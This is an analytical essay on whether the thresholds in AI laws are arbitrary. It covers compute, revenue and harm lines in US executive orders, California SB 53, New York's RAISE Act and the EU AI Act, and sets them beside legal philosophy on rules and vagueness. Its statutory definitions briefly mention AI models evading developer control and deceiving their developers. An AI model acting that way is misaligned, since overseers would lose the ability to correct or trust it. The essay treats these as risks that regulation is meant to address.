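# Whether regulatory lines around future AI capabilities are arbitrary

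## Rules that apply before harm has occurred

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on any artificial intelligence (AI) model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had used that much computation at the time. In February 2025 Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first to pass that threshold.

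Several governments have since adopted or proposed rules of the same form. Each has a threshold, or line, which is the value or condition at which the rule starts to apply. Lawmakers chose these thresholds before any system beyond them had caused the kind of disaster they feared. Critics call such lines arbitrary. Defenders answer that every rule needs a line somewhere, and that waiting for harm may mean acting too late. Much of this dispute depends on the rules, which differ a good deal in what they measure and how much they require.

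### The number in the 2023 order

Developers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, though the order also counted steps on whole numbers. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is the total for the whole of training, not a speed. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) also set a reporting line for computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its full theoretical speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical speed.

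The drafters were worried about dangerous abilities. They defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health and safety. Their examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company cannot test a model for these abilities before it exists, but it can estimate how many operations the training will take, so the count of operations served as a proxy for the abilities.

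Two features of the text show that the drafters understood it this way. They told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so 10^26 applied only until the Secretary did. They also set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which makes little sense unless the number stands for a danger that varies with the kind of data.

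Models above such a line are usually called frontier models. The term ordinarily means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but several laws now define it by training computation instead. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the threshold it set is still in use. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

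### Acting before harm and acting after it

Ex ante rules bind people before harm occurs, while ex post rules respond afterwards. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability is ex post because a victim sues and a court awards damages after the harm, though the prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. Safety regulation is ex ante because officials set requirements that firms must meet whether or not anyone gets hurt.

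Shavell argued that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four conditions. Liability works better where firms know more than regulators about the risks they run. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts need to act only where harm has happened. Regulation works better where the damage could exceed everything a firm owns, because a firm that could never pay in full has too little reason to prevent the largest losses. It also works better where the people responsible might escape a lawsuit, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to them. Frontier AI seems to meet some conditions that favor liability and some that favor regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any government office does, yet a large enough disaster could cost more than a young company can pay. Shavell thought that using both often made sense.

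Even officials who reject a particular AI bill may accept the case for acting early. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He objected to the bill's design but agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53.

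### What a line can measure

Lawmakers and companies have drawn lines on at least five things.

The most common line is a compute threshold, which is set by the amount of computation used to train a model, though people dispute whether that amount indicates how dangerous the model is. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

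A capability threshold depends on what a system can be shown to do, usually by testing. The 2023 order defined dual-use models by a capability threshold but specified no test for it. SB 53 uses capability thresholds indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state's compute threshold determines which developers must do this, but each developer sets its own capability thresholds.

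The size of the feared harm can also trigger a rule. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, that the AI company Anthropic had lobbied for a federal bill under which the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. These casualties are a forecast, so the government could block a model before anyone was hurt.

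A revenue threshold applies to the developer rather than the model. Most of SB 53's duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure is not directly connected to danger. It spares smaller companies a burden, but the legislature conceded in the act's findings that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. Used alone, a revenue threshold would also let a lab with rich investors and no sales train the largest models without taking on any duties. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out this gap in an earlier federal draft.

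The last of the five is time, where the line is a date. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the shorter window and the order's explicit ban on licensing requirements as more favorable to industry.

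### Catastrophic risk as a legal term

The American statutes all aim at catastrophic risk, and they give the phrase a narrower meaning than it has in conversation. In SB 53 it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of these things:

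- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

A thousand separate frauds of a million dollars each would fall outside the definition because no single incident reaches the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. This exclusion brings the idea of marginal risk into the statute, meaning the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it.

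SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same numbers as Anthropic's proposal, but for a different purpose. The act uses computation and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and the definition determines what those companies must look for and write about. A developer above both thresholds must publish a safety framework even if it is convinced that its model could not hurt anyone.

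Other jurisdictions use similar or wider terms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the current US bills set thresholds of between 50 and 100 deaths, along with damages above $1 billion. The European Union's rules also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

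### The main lines in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, October 2026). New York's RAISE Act at first differed from California's law by setting a separate threshold of $100 million in computing costs and by covering models distilled from larger ones. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three competing proposals in Congress, none of which is law.

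| Rule | Where the line lies | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Risk assessment and mitigation | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
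| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Published safety framework | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Framework and independent audits | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Original bill: 10^26 operations, then tiers by revenue and spending | Original: audits and outside verification. Revision adds power to block models | Original in House committees; revised version proposed |
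| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate, December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government testing and safety standards | Discussion draft in the House |

The European line is less rigid than the American ones. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The EU can also designate a smaller model directly. California's threshold is conclusive, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its capabilities are mediocre.

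Lawmakers have also included ways to move the lines. The European Commission may amend its threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027, and the act lists what the department should consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are reasons to prefer a crude number to a subtle judgment. The original FRONTIER bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is odd, because the official would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold since they let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

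### From reports to permission

The more a rule demands of a company that crosses a line, the stronger the reasons for that line need to be. Any proxy will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. If a harmless model is covered, a reporting rule takes up some of the developer's staff time, while a licensing rule makes the developer and its customers wait for a permission that protects nobody. An argument for requiring reports at 10^26 operations may well fail to justify requiring a license at the same threshold. The lighter duty has a drawback too, since reporting a dangerous model does not stop its release.

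The 2023 order was among the lighter of these rules. It required companies to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), how they protected those weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to provoke harmful behavior. Companies did not need approval to train or release a model.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and then to comply with it. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and it normally sends the state a summary of risks from its own internal use of its models every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to provide basic information about each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious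 injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

The incident rule depends more on actual harm than the rest of the act does. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, a model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The original FRONTIER bill dropped the injury condition, so any loss of control would be reportable.

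Illinois requires outside audits, not just self-description by developers. California's legislature considered the same requirement but removed it before passage. The original FRONTIER bill would require a yearly audit of developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in that top tier.

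Under the three newest proposals, Hashim and colleagues write, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, though Representative Lori Trahan's revision of FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable after the fact for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors were still inviting comments on the text when the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model off the market until the government had approved it.

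## What critics mean by "arbitrary"

### Five complaints

People call these thresholds arbitrary for at least five different reasons, and a rule can be open to one of these complaints but not the others.

| Complaint | What it claims | What would prove it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp point | The line cuts a continuum, so cases just above and just below it are alike in everything that matters | Two nearly identical cases that the rule treats very differently | A reason why there must be a line somewhere, and reasons that exclude values far from the chosen one |
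| Wrong measure | The quantity that lawmakers measure does not track the danger | Many harmless cases above the line and many dangerous ones below it | A correlation close enough to support the duties that follow, and no better measure to hand |
| No evidence | Nothing shows that danger lies anywhere near the line | A finding that nobody had grounds to expect danger there, or that models well past the line are harmless | Tests, incidents or sound forecasts that place danger in that region |
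| Bargained number | The figure came from negotiation or convenience, not from the purpose of the rule | A record of the figure moving for unrelated reasons, and no independent reason for where it ended up | A reason for the figure that would hold whoever had proposed it |
| Undefinable state | The rule names a future condition, such as superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), that nobody can define well enough to recognize | Competent examiners applying the definition to the same system and reaching opposite results | A definition with tests on which different examiners agree |

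The complaints about measurement, evidence and definition depend on facts about AI. The complaints that the line is drawn at a sharp point and that its number was bargained over could also be made about speed limits and tax brackets, so we can judge them largely by thinking about how rules work.

### A sharp point on a continuum

In California, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 0.99 × 10^26 is not, though probably no test of their abilities could tell them apart. This objection has the same structure as the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites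 Paradox* (1997) explains that the steps are tempting because words like "heap" seem to be tolerant, meaning that a tiny difference never changes whether the word applies.

The puzzle about grains also applies to the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model trained with a thousand operations cannot help anyone build a weapon, and if one more operation never makes a harmless model dangerous, then no amount of training does. In reverse, if a very capable model needs safeguards, and removing one operation never makes them unnecessary, then the model trained with a thousand operations needs them too. Since the same reasoning implies both that no model needs regulating and that every model does, it cannot count against a line at 10^26 operations in particular.

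Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Epistemicists think that "heap" has an exact boundary which nobody can know. Supervaluationists think that the word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, which all agree about the clear cases, and that a statement is true only if it holds on every one of them. On their view, it is true that some grain turns a non-heap into a heap, but it is not true of any particular grain that it does so. A legislature is in a somewhat similar position, except that it has to pick one of the acceptable boundaries and enforce it. It does not need to solve the paradox, because it is deciding where a duty starts without claiming that danger begins at exactly that point.

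The word "arbitrary" can apply to a point or to a range. A point is arbitrary within a justified range when there are good reasons against values far away on either side but no reason to prefer one value inside the range to another. A range is arbitrary when there are no good reasons against the distant values either. Calling a line arbitrary is much of a criticism only in the second sense. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, concede that there is something "inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. There are still good reasons against a limit of 150, which would make stopping distances too long and crashes too violent, and against a limit of 15, which would make travel too slow. The choice of 65 over 66 comes from a habit of using multiples of five.

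The voting age is similar, since nobody's judgment improves overnight on their eighteenth birthday. The United States lowered the age from 21 to 18 in 1971, and Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007, so people clearly disagree about the right age. But the ages countries have chosen fall within a fairly narrow range.

A computation threshold's order of magnitude matters much more than its exact value. Moving California's threshold from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26 would change hardly anything, but lowering it to the European figure of 10^25 would change a good deal. In September 2024, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, some systems in operation already met the European threshold, but no publicly available model met California's. So lawmakers should explain why they chose one power of ten over another, but they hardly need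 to justify the exact figure.

### Holmes's dissent

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote a well-known defense of such lines in a 1928 dissent. The case, *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*, concerned a Kentucky tax of 20 cents per $100 on recording mortgages, which exempted loans due within five years. The Louisville Gas and Electric Company had issued $18.8 million of thirty-year bonds, paid the tax (about $37,600) under protest, and sued to recover it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans might be identical except that one was payable in 60 months and the other in 59, and called the classification arbitrary.

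Holmes answered that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, even though the change is gradual. Any point will look arbitrary to someone who ignores the need for one, since it could lie a little to either side. Because a line is needed and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it exactly, he thought the Court should accept the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark." Three other justices agreed with him.

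The two opinions are less directly opposed than they look. Sutherland's deeper objection was that the length of a loan might justify a larger or smaller tax, but not taxing one borrower and exempting another. That is closer to the wrong-measure complaint, and Kentucky could not have met it by moving the line a month. Holmes replied that long loans were typically large transactions of the money market, while short ones typically went to needy people who mortgaged their homes, so five years was a rough proxy for a distinction the state could fairly make. His remarks about night and day would not have been enough to justify the tax without this claim about who borrows for how long.

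Sutherland's worry about all-or-nothing treatment also applies to AI. A sharp cutoff matters more when many duties start there at once. SB 53 makes the jump smaller by placing light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on the largest. Arnold and Bernardo recommend going further, with several tiers of duties and exemption procedures. A regulator might, for instance, exempt a model from some requirements if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. They think legislators too often argue over where to put the threshold when a carve-out or a lighter tier would better address the burden that worries them.

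### Why rules misfire, and what the alternative costs

Even a well-placed line gives the wrong result in some cases. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that serves some purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming child. The manager could avoid both errors by asking whether each arrival was likely to be a nuisance, but that would replace the rule with the manager's judgment. If Schauer is right, a critic who finds one harmless model above a threshold of 10^26 operations has shown only that the threshold errs in some cases, as rules do. To show that it is a bad rule, the critic needs to show that such errors are too common or too serious.

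Lawmakers could still prefer judgment to a rule. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, compared the two in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle the content before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court settles it afterwards. Rules are harder to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards are harder to use because every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to decide afresh. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better when the same kind of conduct happens often, and standards when it is rare or varied.

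By that test, frontier AI seems poorly suited to rules, because a few companies train a few very different models. But a developer needs to know whether the law will apply before it pays for a training run, and it can judge that much more reliably from a count of operations than from a phrase like "unreasonable risk". Standards also become clearer only as courts decide cases. Holmes said that a line might be "gradually picked out by successive decisions", but this method requires many cases, and a single case involving frontier AI might be a catastrophe.

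In practice, legislatures mix rules and standards. The vetoed SB 1047 used a standard, "unreasonable risk." SB 53 uses rules to determine which companies it covers, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a standard, "foreseeable and material risk."

In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argued that no legal system can do without vague terms, and that having them is not in itself a failure of the rule of law. He later argued that precision can also produce arbitrary results, when an exact number replaces a judgment that the law's purpose calls for. Critics can object to an AI law that sets a number of operations by saying that nothing special happens at that number, or to one that uses the word "superintelligence" by saying that nobody knows what it covers. Because one of these objections can be made to any wording, neither is much of an argument against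 a particular law on its own.

### A number that came from bargaining

The clearest example of a bargained threshold is the revenue line in SB 53. In early July 2025 the bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. On July 7 Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed exempting smaller developers from rules of this kind. Anthropic gave two examples of thresholds it had discussed internally, annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" and $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and invited startups to say what the thresholds should be.

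Within nine days, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to add a threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had offered as an example for comment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing, explained that the amendment would avoid burdening smaller startups and noted that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure.

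By September 5 the figure was $500 million. In its next analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted the bill to focus on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer. The state's own expert working group had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, because a small company can build an influential and risky model, while a large company from another industry may come under the law when it is only trying out AI.

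This history does not by itself make $500 million an unjustified number, since negotiators can arrive at a figure that serves its purpose and careful study doesn't guarantee one. But it does remove one reason to trust the figure, because nobody can defend it by saying that the legislature derived it from evidence about what compliance costs. The case for $500 million has to rest on reasons that would hold no matter who had proposed it.

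The revenue line exists to keep the heavier duties off companies that would struggle to carry them out, and a fairly wide range of figures would do that. Legislators have to pick one somehow, and bargaining is not obviously a worse method than choosing a round number. Companies know their own costs better than legislators do and reveal something about them when they negotiate, though they also have a motive to exaggerate. Setting the line in the wrong place also has limited consequences, because a frontier developer below it, with revenue of $300 million for example, still has the act's lighter duties.

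However, AI safety advocacy groups sponsored the bill, so the companies were not negotiating only with allies, yet the revenue threshold still changed in the companies' favor. The wish to meet opposition concerns explains why the threshold rose, but not why it stopped at $500 million rather than, say, $5 billion. Because the law's heavier duties depend on revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing developer can become large some time before they apply, and a higher threshold lengthens that delay.

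The $500 million figure has gained a justification since September 2025. New York adopted it in place of the RAISE Act's original line based on computing costs, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, would have captured a different and potentially broader set of companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* expected the change to ease compliance for large developers that operate in several states. The figure is now useful partly because two states share it. That gave New York a good reason to copy California, but it doesn't justify California's original choice of $500 million, and if that choice was a mistake, New York has the same mistake in its law.

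In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) now also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, but with two changes. It counts only revenue from AI, and it also covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever their revenue. In either case, the developer must build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP. Counting only AI revenue addresses the working group's concern about large companies from other industries, and the spending test covers labs with rich investors but no sales. Both changes alter what the threshold measures, so a debate over whether $500 million was too high would not have produced them.

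### Answers to a different complaint

A defender can refute one of the five complaints without answering the others. Holmes's argument addresses the sharp point but assumes that the range is reasonable, so it doesn't answer a critic who doubts that computation has much to do with danger. Evidence that computation closely tracks danger would not help anyone define superintelligence, and a perfectly neutral procedure for choosing the number would not show that there is danger near it.

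SB 1047, the California AI bill debated in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with that much computation. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. Senator Wiener defended the threshold in a letter to Horowitz's firm, saying it excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the bill, told ABC News that the operation count was more or less the best measure available, and that its flaws were a poor argument for doing nothing.

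Wiener's point was about models below the line, but Horowitz was asking about a valuable model above it. Wiener could have replied that SB 1047 did not forbid training a model above 10^26 operations, so a company could still have built the one that cures cancer if it met the bill's safety requirements. That reply would not have answered Hooker, who needed to see data on how risk changes with computation. Aguirre had a fair reply to people who wanted no regulation at all, but Hooker objected to compute thresholds "as currently implemented", which is compatible with wanting better ones.

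## Computing power as the line

Hooker's objection raises the factual question of whether the computation used to train a model indicates how dangerous the model is. The number of operations predicts ability fairly well among models built at about the same time, but badly between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Most of the trouble with fixed thresholds comes from this poor prediction across years.

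### Where the two numbers came from

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification in any of the US or EU policies for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number.

Comparing the two thresholds with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, helps show the likely reasons for them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold is about half that number, and the American one is about five times as high as GPT-4's total. The EU's line therefore covered the best existing models, while the American line covered only models that nobody had yet released.

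Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think either choice can make sense. A line above the best existing models concentrates on the ones whose abilities are hardest to predict, though it may miss some that are already risky. A line at the level of the best existing models is reasonable if these show warning signs, since a government may want to check what companies say about them. Heim and Koessler also consider a lower line, between 10^24 and 10^25 at the time, which would leave a wide margin of safety but cover many models that turn out to be harmless. (A proposed treaty on superintelligence would use 10^24.)

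The wording of the EU's act fits this account because it targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a group that keeps changing. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues cite US proposals to set the threshold above every system already deployed, at 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

Cost probably influenced the choice of line too. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented computing and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rather low rental price. At that cost, hardly anyone would cross the higher line by accident.

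These are reasonable grounds for choosing one power of ten over another. But they all depend on how the thresholds compared with the models and prices of 2023 and 2024, so they weaken as newer models arrive.

### The case for counting operations

More training computation lowers a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Researchers call this regular relationship a scaling law. A model with lower loss is usually better at practical tasks. Greater ability usually brings greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model to do worse things and also rely on it more. Heim and Koessler admit that all three correlations are imperfect, and they call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk.

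A model's abilities can improve abruptly as its loss falls. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But all-or-nothing scores are sometimes the ones that matter, since a cyberattack either succeeds or fails. If dangerous abilities can appear this abruptly, there is a good argument for looking closely at any model much larger than its predecessors, even when nobody can predict what it will be able to do.

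Epoch AI's database offers some indirect evidence of how closely computation and ability are related. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch AI estimated some of the totals from the models' scores on standard tests, a method that works only if computation and scores are related. It checked the method on models with known totals by leaving out each in turn, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close, given that the known totals ranged from under 10^24 to almost 4 × 10^25. However, the check covered only a handful of models. Epoch AI also restricted the comparison to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better, and did not try the method on reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation before they answer.

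Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 was an exception in 2025. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that it used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI had roughly estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the 10^26 line. The same analysis expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier pattern, so the exception may be temporary, but it came from one of the companies that the American rules were mainly written for.

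The practical advantages of counting operations are easier to establish. A developer already has to estimate the total before training to plan its budget, and it cannot easily cheat. Using fewer operations with the same methods produces a worse model, whereas a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less able. Heim and Koessler compare the alternatives, including risk estimates, ability tests and user numbers, none of which is reliably available before a model exists.

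They add that outsiders can verify the total, since a company that rents out computing can see how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. This requires access to the company's records, so it is easy for a regulator with legal powers but quite hard for a journalist or a rival. Working from public information, Epoch AI found 33 models at or above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were probably below the line but could not rule out being above it.

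There is also no standard way to count computation. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run on general data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent, for the general models they knew of. That advice looks dated after GPT-5. The EU and California count the later stages too, and the EU's act also mentions the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

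### Dangerous systems that are small

A small system can do great harm if people use it to make important decisions. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, which used a simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm's inputs included dual nationality and income. Officials wrongly pursued families for debts, some families were separated, and some people killed themselves. No proposed compute threshold would have covered the algorithm.

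Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on computation. They favor rules on how people use AI to address discrimination, and rules covering every general-purpose model to address copyright and privacy. This is a good answer in the EU, where the same act regulates high-risk uses whatever the size of the system. It is weaker where a legislature passes a frontier law and then feels that it has dealt with AI.

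Small models can also be dangerous in the ways that frontier laws are meant to address. MegaSyn was a drug-design tool built to avoid toxic molecules. Pistillo and colleagues report that when researchers reversed it to look for the most toxic molecules, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Biden's order set a lower line for models trained on biological data, but Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits biological tools. These tools need about a hundred times less computation than general models, so a line low enough to matter would cover many laboratories. The quality of the data also affects what the tools can do much more than the amount of computation does.

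For these reasons both papers recommend computation only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the line would have to notify the government and test the model, and the safeguards it has to keep would depend on the results. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

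### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 required more than tests for the models it covered, which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Critics disagreed about whether this line covered too much or too little. Horowitz's example of a model that cures cancer was a complaint that it covered too much, and he also described the bill as a limit on "how much math you're allowed to do." Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more worried that it covered too little. Jernite told ABC News that developers were doing more with smaller models, and that widely used products could cause harm without triggering the bill's scrutiny.

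Newsom's position in his veto message was closer to Jernite's than to Horowitz's. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one.

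Wiener's defense, that the line spared harmless models, does not answer Newsom's objection. Wiener relied on tests of models that existed in 2024, which gave a good reason to leave those models alone. The tests could not show that a model trained two years later, with the same number of operations and better methods, would also be harmless. Wiener did regard the figure as temporary and open to adjustment.

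The bill's second condition, a cost of $100 million, would have raised the effective line over time, while better methods were giving a reason to lower it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so the cost condition was already slightly harder to meet than the computation one. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a model would have needed about 2.8 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million in 2026.

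SB 53, which Newsom signed, has no training-cost condition but uses the same 10^26 threshold, so his complaint about size applies equally to both bills. His two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 imposes much lighter duties. Heim and Koessler advise attaching less burdensome and less final requirements to cruder measures. On that view, a proxy too crude for the first bill could be good enough for SB 53.

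### How quickly the number goes out of date

As researchers find better training methods and better data, a developer needs less computation to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the amount needed halves every 16 months, roughly the pace researchers measured for image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019. The 38 months from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to December 2026 would then include about 2.4 halvings. A model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start could be matched with about 1.9 × 10^25 at the end, which is under the American line but still over the European one.

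If the computing power needed for the same ability halves every 8 months, it falls to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which puts the model under both lines. The model stays above the EU's line only if each halving takes longer than about 11.5 months.

Most recent estimates are faster than that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Anson Ho reviews the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, and guesses that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets sixtyfold by one way of averaging the data and sixteenfold by another, and its author expects about twentyfold.

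The table applies several of these rates to an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023.

| Halving time | Yearly fall | Operations needed in December 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | Under the US line, over the EU's |
| 12 months (Ho's low end) | 2-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | Under the US line, barely over the EU's |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | Under both |
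| 3.6 months (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 | Under both |
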